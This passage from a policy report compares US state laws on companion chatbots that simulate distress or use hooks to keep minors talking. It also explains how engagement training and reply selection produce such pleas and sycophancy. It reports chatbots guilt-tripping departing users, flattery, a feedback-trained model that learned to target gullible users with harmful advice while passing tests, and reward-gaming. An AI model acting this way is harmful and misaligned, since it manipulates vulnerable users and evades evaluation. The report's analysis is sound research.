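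New York's statute has no "reasonable measures" standard. An operator's best defence for a stray plea may be that the law prohibits "design features" that generate such outputs, and that one odd sentence among millions is not a design feature. The attorney general could reply that an operator who gives a chatbot a human persona has designed it to produce such sentences. The attorney general may also issue regulations, which could clarify the boundary before a court has to rule on it.

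### Seven other states

Connecticut's law is the closest to Washington's. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lists the same four feelings and three ways of leaving. It became law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). But the Act covers simulated distress only as part of a "manipulative technique that is intended to extend interaction". If a model pleads with a user to stay despite instructions not to, its operator could argue that nobody intended to extend the interaction.

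Connecticut also sets a different standard of care, requiring operators to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards". The strength of this requirement depends on industry practice, so it is weak if most companies let their characters plead and would become stronger if large companies agreed to stop. Tobey and colleagues say the law depends on whether harmful behaviour was reasonably foreseeable, but the enacted section uses the industry-standards test instead. Other parts of the list are also vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that "inappropriate emotional dependence", a phrase also used in Washington's law, is not fully defined.

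The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires reasonable measures against simulated distress, guilt, abandonment or loneliness. Unlike the others, it also applies when a user attempts to turn off notifications. It may be narrower than Washington's clause, however, because it applies when a user "attempts" to leave or cut back, while Washington's requires only an indication of a desire to do so. A girl who writes "I wish I didn't spend so much time on here" has expressed a desire to use the app less but has not yet tried to. The governor had signed the bill by 15 May, according to the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

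Hawaii has no distress provision, but it may have a stronger rule. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) bars operators from letting a companion "generate outputs to discourage disengagement" when the user is a minor. The clause does not mention feelings. It also omits the phrase "reasonable measures", which appears in the next item, on sexual content, and this suggests that legislators meant the ban to be strict. The act took effect when the governor signed it on 14 July 2026, and this is the only clause compared here that operators must already obey.

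Colorado and Idaho regulate simulated emotional dependence. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), the official summary of Colorado's enacted law, lists a duty to take "technically feasible measures" against "statements that simulate emotional dependence". It mentions no rule about users leaving a conversation. The Idaho Legislature (2026) uses the same phrase, also without tying it to a user leaving. As in Oregon, the phrase appears among statements that would make reasonable people think they were talking to a human. "I can't cope without you" fits this wording in either state, but "I'll be sad when you're gone" might not, because it expresses sadness without dependence.

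For Iowa and Nebraska, Tobey and colleagues report only that such laws generally require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. It is unclear from their account whether either state has a distress provision.

### How the three laws apply to hard cases

No court has interpreted the Washington, Oregon or New York provisions, so the likely results below are based on their wording. Each example assumes that the user is a minor and that the law covers the product.

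| What the chatbot does | Washington | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I'll miss you, sleep well" | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlawful |
| Tells a child who asks that it will be sad | Probably unlawful if the child wants to go | Doubtful | Unlawful |
| Makes a character weep in the user's story | Lawful, unless the tears answer the user's own goodbye | Lawful, with the same doubt | Lawful as narration; probably unlawful if the chatbot plays a human character |
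| Says "one more thing before you go" | Doubtful, under the clause on breaks | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if it suggests no feeling or relationship |
| Asks a suicidal teenager to stay until help is reached | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, with the clearest support | Doubtful if it expresses worry |

A chatbot might answer a child's goodnight with "I'll miss you, sleep well." The child's goodnight meets the trigger in Washington and Oregon. Missing someone is a mild form of loneliness, but the message also tells the child to sleep. An operator in Washington could argue that a reply which lets the user go is hardly manipulative. However, the statute refers to prolonging an emotional *relationship*, and a chatbot that says "I'll miss you" every night may prolong one even if it ends each conversation on time. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* warns that borderline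 techniques become riskier over sustained interactions, where a companion might use them many times.

In Oregon, the message is unsolicited because the child did not ask to be missed, so the dispute would be over whether it expresses loneliness or seeks sympathy. Connecticut's law would probably not cover the message, because it requires an intention to extend the interaction. New York's law prohibits it much more clearly, since missing someone is a human emotion and implies a relationship. "Sleep well" alone would be safe in all three states.

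A child might ask a chatbot "Will you be sad if I go?" when about to close the laptop, or out of curiosity in the middle of a game. Only the first child has clearly indicated a wish to leave. If the chatbot answers that child "Yes, I'd be so lonely", Washington's clause probably applies, because it has no exception for distress that the user asked about. The operator's best argument would be that the child's question prompted the answer, rather than the wish to leave.

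That argument is stronger in Oregon. The child solicited a statement about the chatbot's feelings, though perhaps not a plea. The answer might still be covered by the words on guilt and sympathy, or by the clause on misrepresenting capabilities, which expressly includes direct questions. In New York, it makes no difference that the child asked. A chatbot could avoid the problem in every state by replying that it is a program, does not get sad and will work the same way tomorrow.

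Suppose a 15-year-old is writing a story with a chatbot about a sailor leaving home, and the chatbot writes that the sailor's sister weeps on the quay. The distress clauses in Washington and Oregon do not apply, because the user is not leaving. The case is harder if the teenager types "I have to stop here for tonight" and the sister begs for one more chapter. Neither statute requires the simulated feelings to be the chatbot's own, so putting the plea in a character's mouth may not protect the operator. In Oregon, the operator could also argue that the user had asked for an emotional story, but that request does not obviously cover a character pleading with the user to stay.

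New York's wording treats narration and role-play differently. A chatbot that writes "Mara wept" does not suggest that it is Mara. If it speaks as Mara, it presents itself as a "fictional individual or character" who is human, and the statute covers that even if the teenager knows it is a game. Read literally, the statute prohibits much ordinary role-play with minors, including a chatbot playing a cheerful Roman soldier for a history lesson. It is unclear whether a first-person story counts as narration or role-play.

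### The hook that contains no distress

In the Harvard experiment, the message "before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people in the chat longer than any other tactic. It contains no expression of loneliness, guilt or abandonment and no appeal for sympathy, so the distress provisions in Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and Georgia do not cover it.

Another Washington clause, on "statements designed to discourage taking breaks", might cover the teaser. Connecticut and Georgia have close equivalents. Logging off for the night is arguably a break, and the purpose of a teaser is to delay it. The teaser is clearly "designed" to do so if an operator instructs its characters to answer every goodbye with one, but much less clearly if the model has simply learned from fiction that conversations end on a cliffhanger. Washington's open-ended definition of manipulative techniques could also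 apply, but only if the teaser prolongs an emotional relationship. It would not cover an unfinished fact about sharks, which prolongs only the conversation.

Of the laws with a distress provision, Oregon's least restricts hooks such as promising to reveal a secret if the user stays. It requires chatbots to remind minors to take breaks but does not ban statements that discourage breaks. Its ban on systems of rewards that maximise a user's time might cover an app that routinely makes such promises, but a single promise is hardly a "system".

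New York's broad rule leaves a gap for teasers too. "I want to tell you something" might suggest a human desire, and "there's something I've never told anyone" implies a relationship. An operator could remove both phrases and still have the chatbot encourage a child to stay by asking, "One more clue before you log off?" The law also prohibits outputs that optimise engagement, but only those that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails, and a clue in a quiz need not do that. New York's attorney general can prohibit more features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, but a plain teaser may do neither.

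Hawaii's ban on outputs "to discourage disengagement" fits the teaser best, because it depends on a message's effect on someone who is leaving and does not require any particular emotion. A court might still read "to" as requiring a purpose. The court would also have to distinguish teasers from useful interruptions, such as "you haven't saved your essay".

Oregon's distress provision also may not cover another tactic from the Harvard audit, in which a character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." The character is controlling, but it shows no distress and seeks no pity. Washington's clause on breaks probably covers the tactic, and in New York the grab is relevant because it suggests that the chatbot is human.

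### Asking a suicidal teenager to stay

Suppose a 16-year-old writes that she wants to die and then types "bye". The chatbot replies, "Please don't go yet. I'm worried about you. Stay here until you've reached the crisis line or an adult is with you." On the surface, this resembles the pleas that legislators set out to ban, because it expresses worry and urges her to stay after she has indicated a wish to end the conversation.

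Washington's distress provision has no exception for emergencies, but its general description helps the operator because the reply directs the girl to other people and does not try to prolong her relationship with the chatbot. The statute separately requires a protocol that refers suicidal users to crisis services. A court would probably read the two duties together and find that "reasonable measures" against manipulation do not include blocking a crisis message.

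Oregon's law gives the operator firmer support. When a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices. If clinicians advise keeping the person in contact until help is available, the operator can cite that duty. That support is weaker for a first reply, before any referral, and "I'm worried about you" could still look like an attempt to arouse sympathy.

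New York's law creates more risk for a chatbot responding to a crisis. "I'm worried about you" suggests a human emotion, "please don't go yet" may be an emotional appeal, and the statute has no crisis exception. It leaves in place the crisis protocol in New York's 2025 law, which a chatbot can follow without claiming any feelings: "Call or text 988 now, and keep this chat open until you reach someone." Whether such a message would work as well with a frightened teenager as one that sounds worried is a clinical question, but the statute makes no allowance for the worried message even if it works better.

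Hawaii's clause has the same problem, more severely. Any request to stay discourages disengagement, even one phrased without emotion, so the clause covers the crisis message as well as the curiosity hook. Hawaii also requires a crisis protocol, and a court would surely hesitate to punish an operator for following it. An express exception for messages that keep a user in contact until help is available would remove the doubt in both states.

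## Engagement-maximising design: how it is trained and how the law describes it

Several of the state laws depend on whether somebody "designed" a chatbot's words or had a "purpose" in delivering them. Those terms suit a script better than a language model, which can produce clingy or flattering replies even if nobody wrote a rule requiring them. Such replies can come from the text the model imitates, the character it plays, the ratings used to train it, or software that picks among its possible replies. Only some of these cases involve engagement-maximising design, meaning training, features or messages that a company chooses because they increase use.

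### How a chatbot learns to cling

A language model first learns to continue human writing, including many scenes in which a character begs a departing lover to stay. A model that continues such a scene may plead simply because a plea is a likely next line. Operators can strengthen this tendency through the text they choose for further training. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) reports that Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, trained its chatbot further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

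A character description that includes words like "devoted" or "jealous" can push the model the same way, because the most faithful performance is a needy one and developers work hard to make models faithful. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models that Meta built for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between the second version and the eighth, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. This helps users who want a consistent character, but it also means that if a user writes a character who is terrified of abandonment, the model will play it that way.

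Developers then tune the model on people's judgements. Raters compare two replies, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. In the standard version, which Meta used, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Raters should therefore prefer a reply that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If raters enjoy reading that a character missed them, the chatbot will say so more often, even if nobody at the company discussed how it should handle goodbyes.

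### Choosing the reply most likely to keep the user

Software can also favour clinging replies without changing the chatbot at all. The model drafts several replies, a reward model estimates how likely the user is to continue after each, and the app shows only the winner. For a conversation h and n drafts r₁ to rₙ, the rule is:

reply shown = the rᵢ with the highest P(user continues | h, rᵢ).

Suppose a user writes "Goodnight, I'm going to bed" and the app drafts four replies. The numbers here are invented.

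| Draft | Predicted chance that the user continues |
|---|---|
| "Goodnight, sleep well." | 6% |
| "Night! Good luck with the exam tomorrow." | 14% |
| "Already? I'll be so lonely without you." | 29% |
| "Wait, there's something I never told you." | 45% |

The app sends the fourth message, which is a teaser. If the model had not drafted a teaser, the app would have sent the third. The rule includes no terms for loneliness, secrets or bedtime.

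Selecting the highest-scoring draft can make an occasional type of reply frequent. Suppose that, without selection, a model answers one goodnight in ten with a plea or a teaser, and that such replies always score highest. The user then sees one whenever at least one of the n drafts contains a plea or a teaser, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 34% with four drafts and 81% with sixteen.

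The prediction is also flawed if it treats any further message as continuing the conversation, because that includes messages like "I said I'm going." In the Harvard experiment on farewells, most people who wrote back after a manipulative reply were repeating that they wanted to leave, but a reward model trained on such data would still score the pleading as successful.

### Chai Research's experiments

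Chai Research published this method in 2023, when its app had, by its own account, millions of daily users. Irvine and colleagues used 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, and labelled the replies automatically. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. A stricter label that required two further messages from the user worked better, but it would still count a reply to a goodbye as engaging if the user then had to say goodbye twice more.

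The company tested the method on its customers by randomly assigning some to the ordinary chatbot and others to the same chatbot with a reward model choosing among four drafts. It compared the length of their conversations over at least twelve hours, then tested the most promising versions for thirty days with groups of at least 10,000 new users.

One of the thirty-day tests compared three things the reward model could predict. The gains are relative to the chatbot without selection.

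| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 users in 100 would have come back on day 30 anyway, a gain of 30.3% means that about 13 did. In shorter tests, selection lengthened conversations by up to 70% according to the paper's abstract, but the figure for the best version in the main results table is 51%. The paper still contains placeholders such as "X%" where numbers should be, so its finer details deserve some caution.

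The method that predicted whether the user would continue lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back. Some of the extra minutes evidently came from people who did not much like what they were reading. An operator that depends on subscriptions would therefore have a commercial reason not to maximise minutes alone.

Irvine and colleagues treated long conversations and return visits as signs that users were enjoying themselves. They did not measure loneliness or dependence, or count how often the selected replies pleaded with users. In the Harvard audit two years later, five apps gave manipulative replies, and Chai did so least often. The audit could not show how Chai was choosing replies by then, but the result is a reason not to assume that a company optimising for engagement must have the clingiest characters.

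### Engagement as a training target at Meta

Meta built a similar signal into the model itself. The model's main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used those predictions to help select training examples for the next version. A model trained this way needs no separate software to select replies when a teenager says goodnight, because the preference is already in its weights, so an investigator would have to look for it in training records.

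After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions in week-long comparisons on randomly chosen users. Seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

The exception was the twelfth version overall. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to write replies that scored well, partly by filling them with emojis, but appealed less to real users. Meta then limited how far a new version could outscore the old one.

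The measures that Nie and colleagues list for routine monitoring include emojis, preachiness, needless refusals and positive tone. None covers how a character responds when someone wants to leave, or whether users come to depend on it. Meta checked for safety violations separately, but a team that doesn't track how characters respond to goodbyes would notice a clinging character mainly through a rise in engagement.

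### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model praised users extravagantly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

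In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that its training combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes, including to memory, together weakened the main signal restraining sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

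The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but a trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect that it pleases them too much. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it relied on the positive test and trial results.

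OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery. But it shows that a leading developer could accidentally introduce the behaviour into a product with 500 million weekly users.

### What controlled studies add

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

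The researchers then had only 2% of the users rate this way, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model often scored no worse than before. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

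The researchers had built the ratings to be exploitable, so the study shows what such training can produce but is little evidence of how often it happens in real products. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing, quotes the study's model urging a recovering addict named Pedro to take "a small hit of meth", but does not mention that the researchers had trained the model on ratings that rewarded such answers.

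Human ratings seem to favour flattery less than this simulation might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In one, the chosen reply was more validating in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of about 11 percentage points. In the other two, the gaps were 9 and 1.5 points. People often preferred validation when the user was right, which is reasonable. But voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, also favoured it by 23 points when a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim. In the collection with the smallest overall gap, raters slightly preferred the less validating reply in such cases.

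The same team found that well-meant instructions can lead to flattery. Developers often have one AI grade another's replies against a written rubric. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rubrics for twenty such values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Rubrics for twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

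Memory had a larger effect. The team gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that invited undeserved agreement. Such agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Companion apps insert notes about the user in much the same way. However, the profiles in this test were synthetic, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

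It is less clear at which stage of training the tendency arises. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that preference training causes it as mostly observational. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of small open models before and after the later stages of training. Models trained only to imitate text already shifted towards a wrong answer when the question came with someone's claim that it was right, but they mostly kept their own answers when a user objected. Every version with later training gave in to such objections more often than the model it came from.

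The training studies trace what makes chatbots agree with users, but a chatbot could correct a girl's chemistry and still beg her to stay. The Harvard audit counted such pleas without tracing their cause. None of these studies trained two companions that differed only in whether they received an engagement signal, then compared how they responded when a user said goodbye. It is reasonable to infer from how engagement training works that it makes chatbots plead with users to stay, but researchers have not yet demonstrated this.

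### What each clause would require someone to prove

A law can target an operator's purpose, a feature of the product or the words the chatbot produces. Which of these it targets determines what evidence an enforcer needs.

| Clause | Target | Likely proof |
|---|---|---|
| California (dropped): unpredictable rewards, or encouraging more use | Feature or output | Timing of rewards; messages to users |
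| Oregon: system of rewards or affirmations | Feature and purpose | The system, and records of why the operator built it |
| Washington: excessive praise | Output and design | Transcripts, and evidence of what the praise was for |
| Washington: prompts to return for support or company | Output | Notifications and chat logs |
| Washington: discouraging breaks; promoting isolation | Output and design | Transcripts, and evidence of design |
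| Washington: secrecy from parents | Output | Transcripts |
| Washington: spending to keep the relationship | Output | Wording of the offer |
| New York: flattery or sycophancy | Output | Replies, and grounds for calling them flattery |
| New York: reuse of older personal information | Feature | Memory records |
| New York: engagement that supersedes guardrails | Output and its effect | A safeguard, and a reply that overrode it |

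### Variable rewards and the clause California dropped

The idea behind the reward clauses comes from animal experiments. In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner studied pigeons that pecked a disc for grain. When grain came after a fixed number of pecks, the birds tended to pause after each reward. When the number varied unpredictably around an average, they pecked quickly and steadily. Habits built on unpredictable rewards also fade more slowly once the rewards stop, because long runs without a reward are already familiar. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule.

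A companion app can offer unpredictable rewards on purpose, for example by unlocking a character's secret or a new picture after a random number of messages. It can also do so by accident, because some replies happen to be much more tender or funny than others, and a button that generates a new reply lets the user try again immediately.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, made this argument in a 2025 letter to state senators, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025). The group warned that "variable reward" mechanisms had long increased engagement in other digital products, often at the expense of mental health. The argument is by analogy, since the letter as quoted includes no test of unpredictability in chatbots.

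An early version of the bill that became California's first companion chatbot law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals" or after a varying number of actions, and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), this requirement first protected only minors, and an amendment then extended it to every user.

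Neither part required proof of purpose, and both were hard to limit. The first part would have covered almost any chatbot if a warm reply counts as a reward, because almost all chatbots give warm replies unpredictably. Counting only points and prizes as rewards would have excluded most of what makes a character appealing. The second part was broader still, because even "Tell me more" encourages a response.

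In a July 2025 analysis, the Assembly's privacy committee interpreted the clause in a way that brought it close to today's distress provisions. It said operators would have to avoid "emotional cues at unpredictable intervals", such as unsolicited messages saying "I miss you". This example does not fit the psychology of rewards well. A message that makes a child feel guilty is hardly a reward, and if she answers to relieve the guilt, the relief strengthens the habit, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. A later committee analysis, also titled *SB 243*, restated the clause as a ban on a "variable reinforcement schedule".

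The bill's 4 September 2025 version no longer contained the rewards clause. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says that Assembly amendments "significantly narrow" the bill and eliminate outside audits, but gives no reason for removing the clause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, had attacked the clause as a restriction on speech and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify it, especially for adults. The trade associations' objections quoted by the committees focused on the definition of a companion chatbot, the reminders, the audits and private lawsuits. Either group may have influenced the change. The floor analysis still included the foundation's complaint about "Section 22602(a)", although by then that section covered telling users that they are talking to a machine.

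### Oregon: rewards with a purpose

Oregon revived the idea in 2026, for minors only and with a purpose test. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's text requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" in order to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a user spends with it. This applies whether the system runs "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so the rewards need not be unpredictable. A daily login streak, for example, is covered if the operator's purpose is to keep children in the app for longer.

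The word "affirmations" extends the clause from points and badges to language. A character that tells a boy he is special every hundred messages is delivering affirmations through a system, but one that occasionally says so because the model's tone is warm probably isn't.

Chai's method is a harder case. The "reward" in a reward model is a number that the software assigns to a draft and the user never receives. But if the software keeps choosing affectionate drafts because they prolong conversations, the user receives repeated affirmations, and the operator has written its purpose into the selection rule. A plaintiff could reasonably call that a system. The operator could reply that the rule selects whatever keeps people talking, and that affirmations are only one of the results.

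Proof of purpose would have to come mainly from a company's internal records, such as product plans, training objectives and evaluations of new versions based on minutes of use. Chai and Meta have voluntarily published material of this kind. A smaller operator that buys a model from another company and adds a few character descriptions may have no such records.

The purpose test is also too broad in one respect. Because "reinforcing behavior" is enough on its own, the clause could cover a companion that gives a child a gold star for brushing her teeth. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education, but not a general companion that encourages good habits. A court would probably hesitate to impose a penalty for the gold star, though the wording gives it little basis for refusing.

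### Washington: praise, return prompts, isolation and spending

Only some items on Washington's list of manipulative engagement techniques use the word "designed". The Washington State Legislature restricts praise only if it is "excessive" and "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". It also restricts statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" or to suggest that a minor needs to return often, and outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or exclusive reliance on the chatbot. The items on prompting a user to return for companionship, on keeping secrets from parents and on spending money do not use the word.

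"Designed" could refer to a sentence's apparent function. "Your friends don't understand you like I do" serves to isolate a child regardless of who or what wrote it, so on this reading a transcript would be enough evidence. The word could also mean that someone at the company intended the effect. An enforcer would then need internal evidence, and how the operator trained the model would matter a great deal. A company that rewarded its model for keeping users in the chat would struggle to deny that it designed the praise to prolong use. A company that asked only for supportiveness and got flattery, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, would have a stronger defence.

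Return prompts are easier to prove because the message is the evidence, as when an app sends a 13-year-old the notification "Luna is waiting to hear about your day". "Your revision plan is ready" also prompts the child to return, but for schoolwork, so this item does not cover it. The *Model State Law* drafted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes "companionship nudging" in almost the same words. Its rule is stricter, since operators must ensure that minors have no access to the feature, whereas Washington requires reasonable measures.

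A friendly goodbye can raise the same issue. In one of the cases Chen and Hiniker collected, a companion chatbot told a man it wanted to hear all about his day that night, which was arguably a prompt to return for company. Saying this to a minor once is ordinary politeness, but it looks much more like the pattern legislators had in mind if the chatbot ends every conversation that way, so an enforcer would want months of logs.

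The spending item covers soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other payments "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A character that says "Unlock more messages or I'll have to leave you" clearly qualifies, while a plain subscription screen does not. The app in which quarrels used up the day's free messages falls between them. It meets the definition if the character asks the user to pay so that they can make up. If the character stays angry until a payment screen appears, the pressure may be just as strong, but the user is never told that the relationship depends on paying.

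### New York: flattery, memory and safeguards

The New York State Senate's text prohibits features that generate outputs engaging in "flattery or sycophancy". It defines neither term, and it leaves out the qualifiers "excessive" and "designed". Read literally, it covers "What a brilliant question!" as well as telling a boy that he is right to stop taking his medicine. An enforcer would not need to prove motive, which is an advantage when the evidence of motive would have to be found in a training run. But the enforcer would have to distinguish sycophancy from deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to label every claim in their test as sound or unsound before they could grade the replies. All 14 of the models they tested wrongly agreed with some claims, at rates between 0.2% and 48% before the researchers added any profile. If a single instance is enough to break the law, no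 current chatbot is likely to comply.

Another New York clause prohibits chatbots from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life that they acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Investigators could check compliance by examining what the software stores and adds to the model's input, without judging the tone of any reply. The clause would reduce the personal context available to models, which the research does connect to sycophancy because it made models more agreeable in the tests. But it would also stop a chatbot from asking on Thursday about the chemistry exam a boy mentioned on Monday, or from taking into account what he had said about feeling hopeless.

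New York prohibits encouraging a minor to keep interactions secret, to "self-isolate" or to avoid seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults. The enforcer only has to show that a design feature generates such encouragement. The list does not mention spending, so a cheerful sales pitch that claims no feelings or friendship would probably be lawful.

The clause that comes closest to naming engagement-maximising design prohibits outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. The wording is ungrammatical but probably means that engagement must not override safety. The GPT-4o update fits that description, because a signal based on user approval weakened the one that restrained flattery. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to identify a guardrail and an output that overrode it to increase engagement. This favours careless operators,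 whose chatbots have fewer guardrails to override. A company that trained its characters purely for longer conversations, and never limited how they answer a goodbye, could argue that the clause does not apply to it.

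## Why lawmakers regard a chatbot's plea to stay as manipulation

A chatbot's plea to stay is one of the few methods of keeping customers that several legislatures have singled out. The new statutes leave most others, such as loyalty points and cliffhangers, alone. Lawmakers have explained more fully why companion chatbots worry them than why these pleas do. The case against the pleas is stronger when lawmakers' reasons are combined with older ideas about manipulation and unfair trading.

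### The reasons lawmakers gave

The Washington State Legislature wrote its reasons into the act, which passed the House 74 to 21 and the Senate 43 to 5. It found that companion chatbots, "unlike social media platforms or video games", are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". It also found that their long, personalised conversations may influence what users believe, feel and do, and that minors are at greater risk of emotional dependency. The legislature acknowledged that chatbots can offer accessible emotional support. Its findings explain why the state regulates companion chatbots, but they do not mention goodbyes or explain why the act lists simulated loneliness among the forbidden techniques.

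The sponsor's memo for New York's S9051B comes closer to explaining this view. As Brinsa summarises it in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, exploiting the users' attachment and making them feel guilty so that they stay longer.

In public, sponsors talked mostly about deaths, which do little to explain a rule about ordinary goodbyes. Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the Washington Senate's version of the bill, said lawsuits and news reports about suicides had alarmed her (Sanford, 2026, *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*). Alex Bores, the New York bill's Assembly sponsor, cited Adam Raine's case before his chamber passed the bill unanimously (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

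Researchers and advocates focused more on design. Katie Davis, co-director of the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, told a House committee in January 2026 that "a new set of manipulative designs" was emerging to keep teenagers talking about highly personal topics. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance accuses technology companies of disrupting communities "for the sake of profit and increased engagement".

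Common Sense Media helped develop the New York bill and then campaigned for it. Its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, argues that emotional mirroring, persistent validation and constant availability produce an "artificially accelerated attachment" that can displace real relationships. Torney, also of Common Sense Media, told the US Senate that personal pronouns and descriptions of feelings help chatbots form such bonds.

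Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association replied at the January hearing that the state risked legislating from "rare, horrific outliers". That is a fair objection to treating a few suicides as typical of chatbot use, but it is a weaker objection to a rule on pleading, which was fairly common in several companion apps in the Harvard audit.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

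Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but they usually distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define persuasion as an open appeal to another person's power to decide, and coercion as restricting that person's acceptable options. They define manipulation as "hidden influence" that exploits someone's weaknesses to steer a decision. Manipulators often use deception, which works by creating a false belief, but in their view manipulation can also happen without it.

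The difference is easier to see in what a chatbot might say to a boy who wants to log off:

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives a reason he can weigh | "Your essay is due tomorrow and only the ending is missing." |
| Coercion | Removes an acceptable option | "If you leave now, I'll delete your story." |
| Deception | Creates a false belief | "The app will break if you close it during an update." |
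| Manipulation | Exploits a weakness or applies emotional pressure | "After everything we've shared, you're just going to leave me here?" |

The categories overlap. The last example may also deceive a boy who believes that the chatbot will be sitting alone.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, which is a problem for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Its list of familiar manipulative tactics includes making someone feel guilty about a choice and threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship, and a chatbot can do both in one sentence when it pleads with a user to stay.

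The entry describes several ways around the problem. One is to require that the intention be hidden, even if the influence is not. A girl who reads "I'll be so lonely" knows the message is a plea for her to stay, but she may not know that an operator has tuned its software to prolong conversations. Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion, an account that fits a plea more easily because it doesn't require anything to be hidden.

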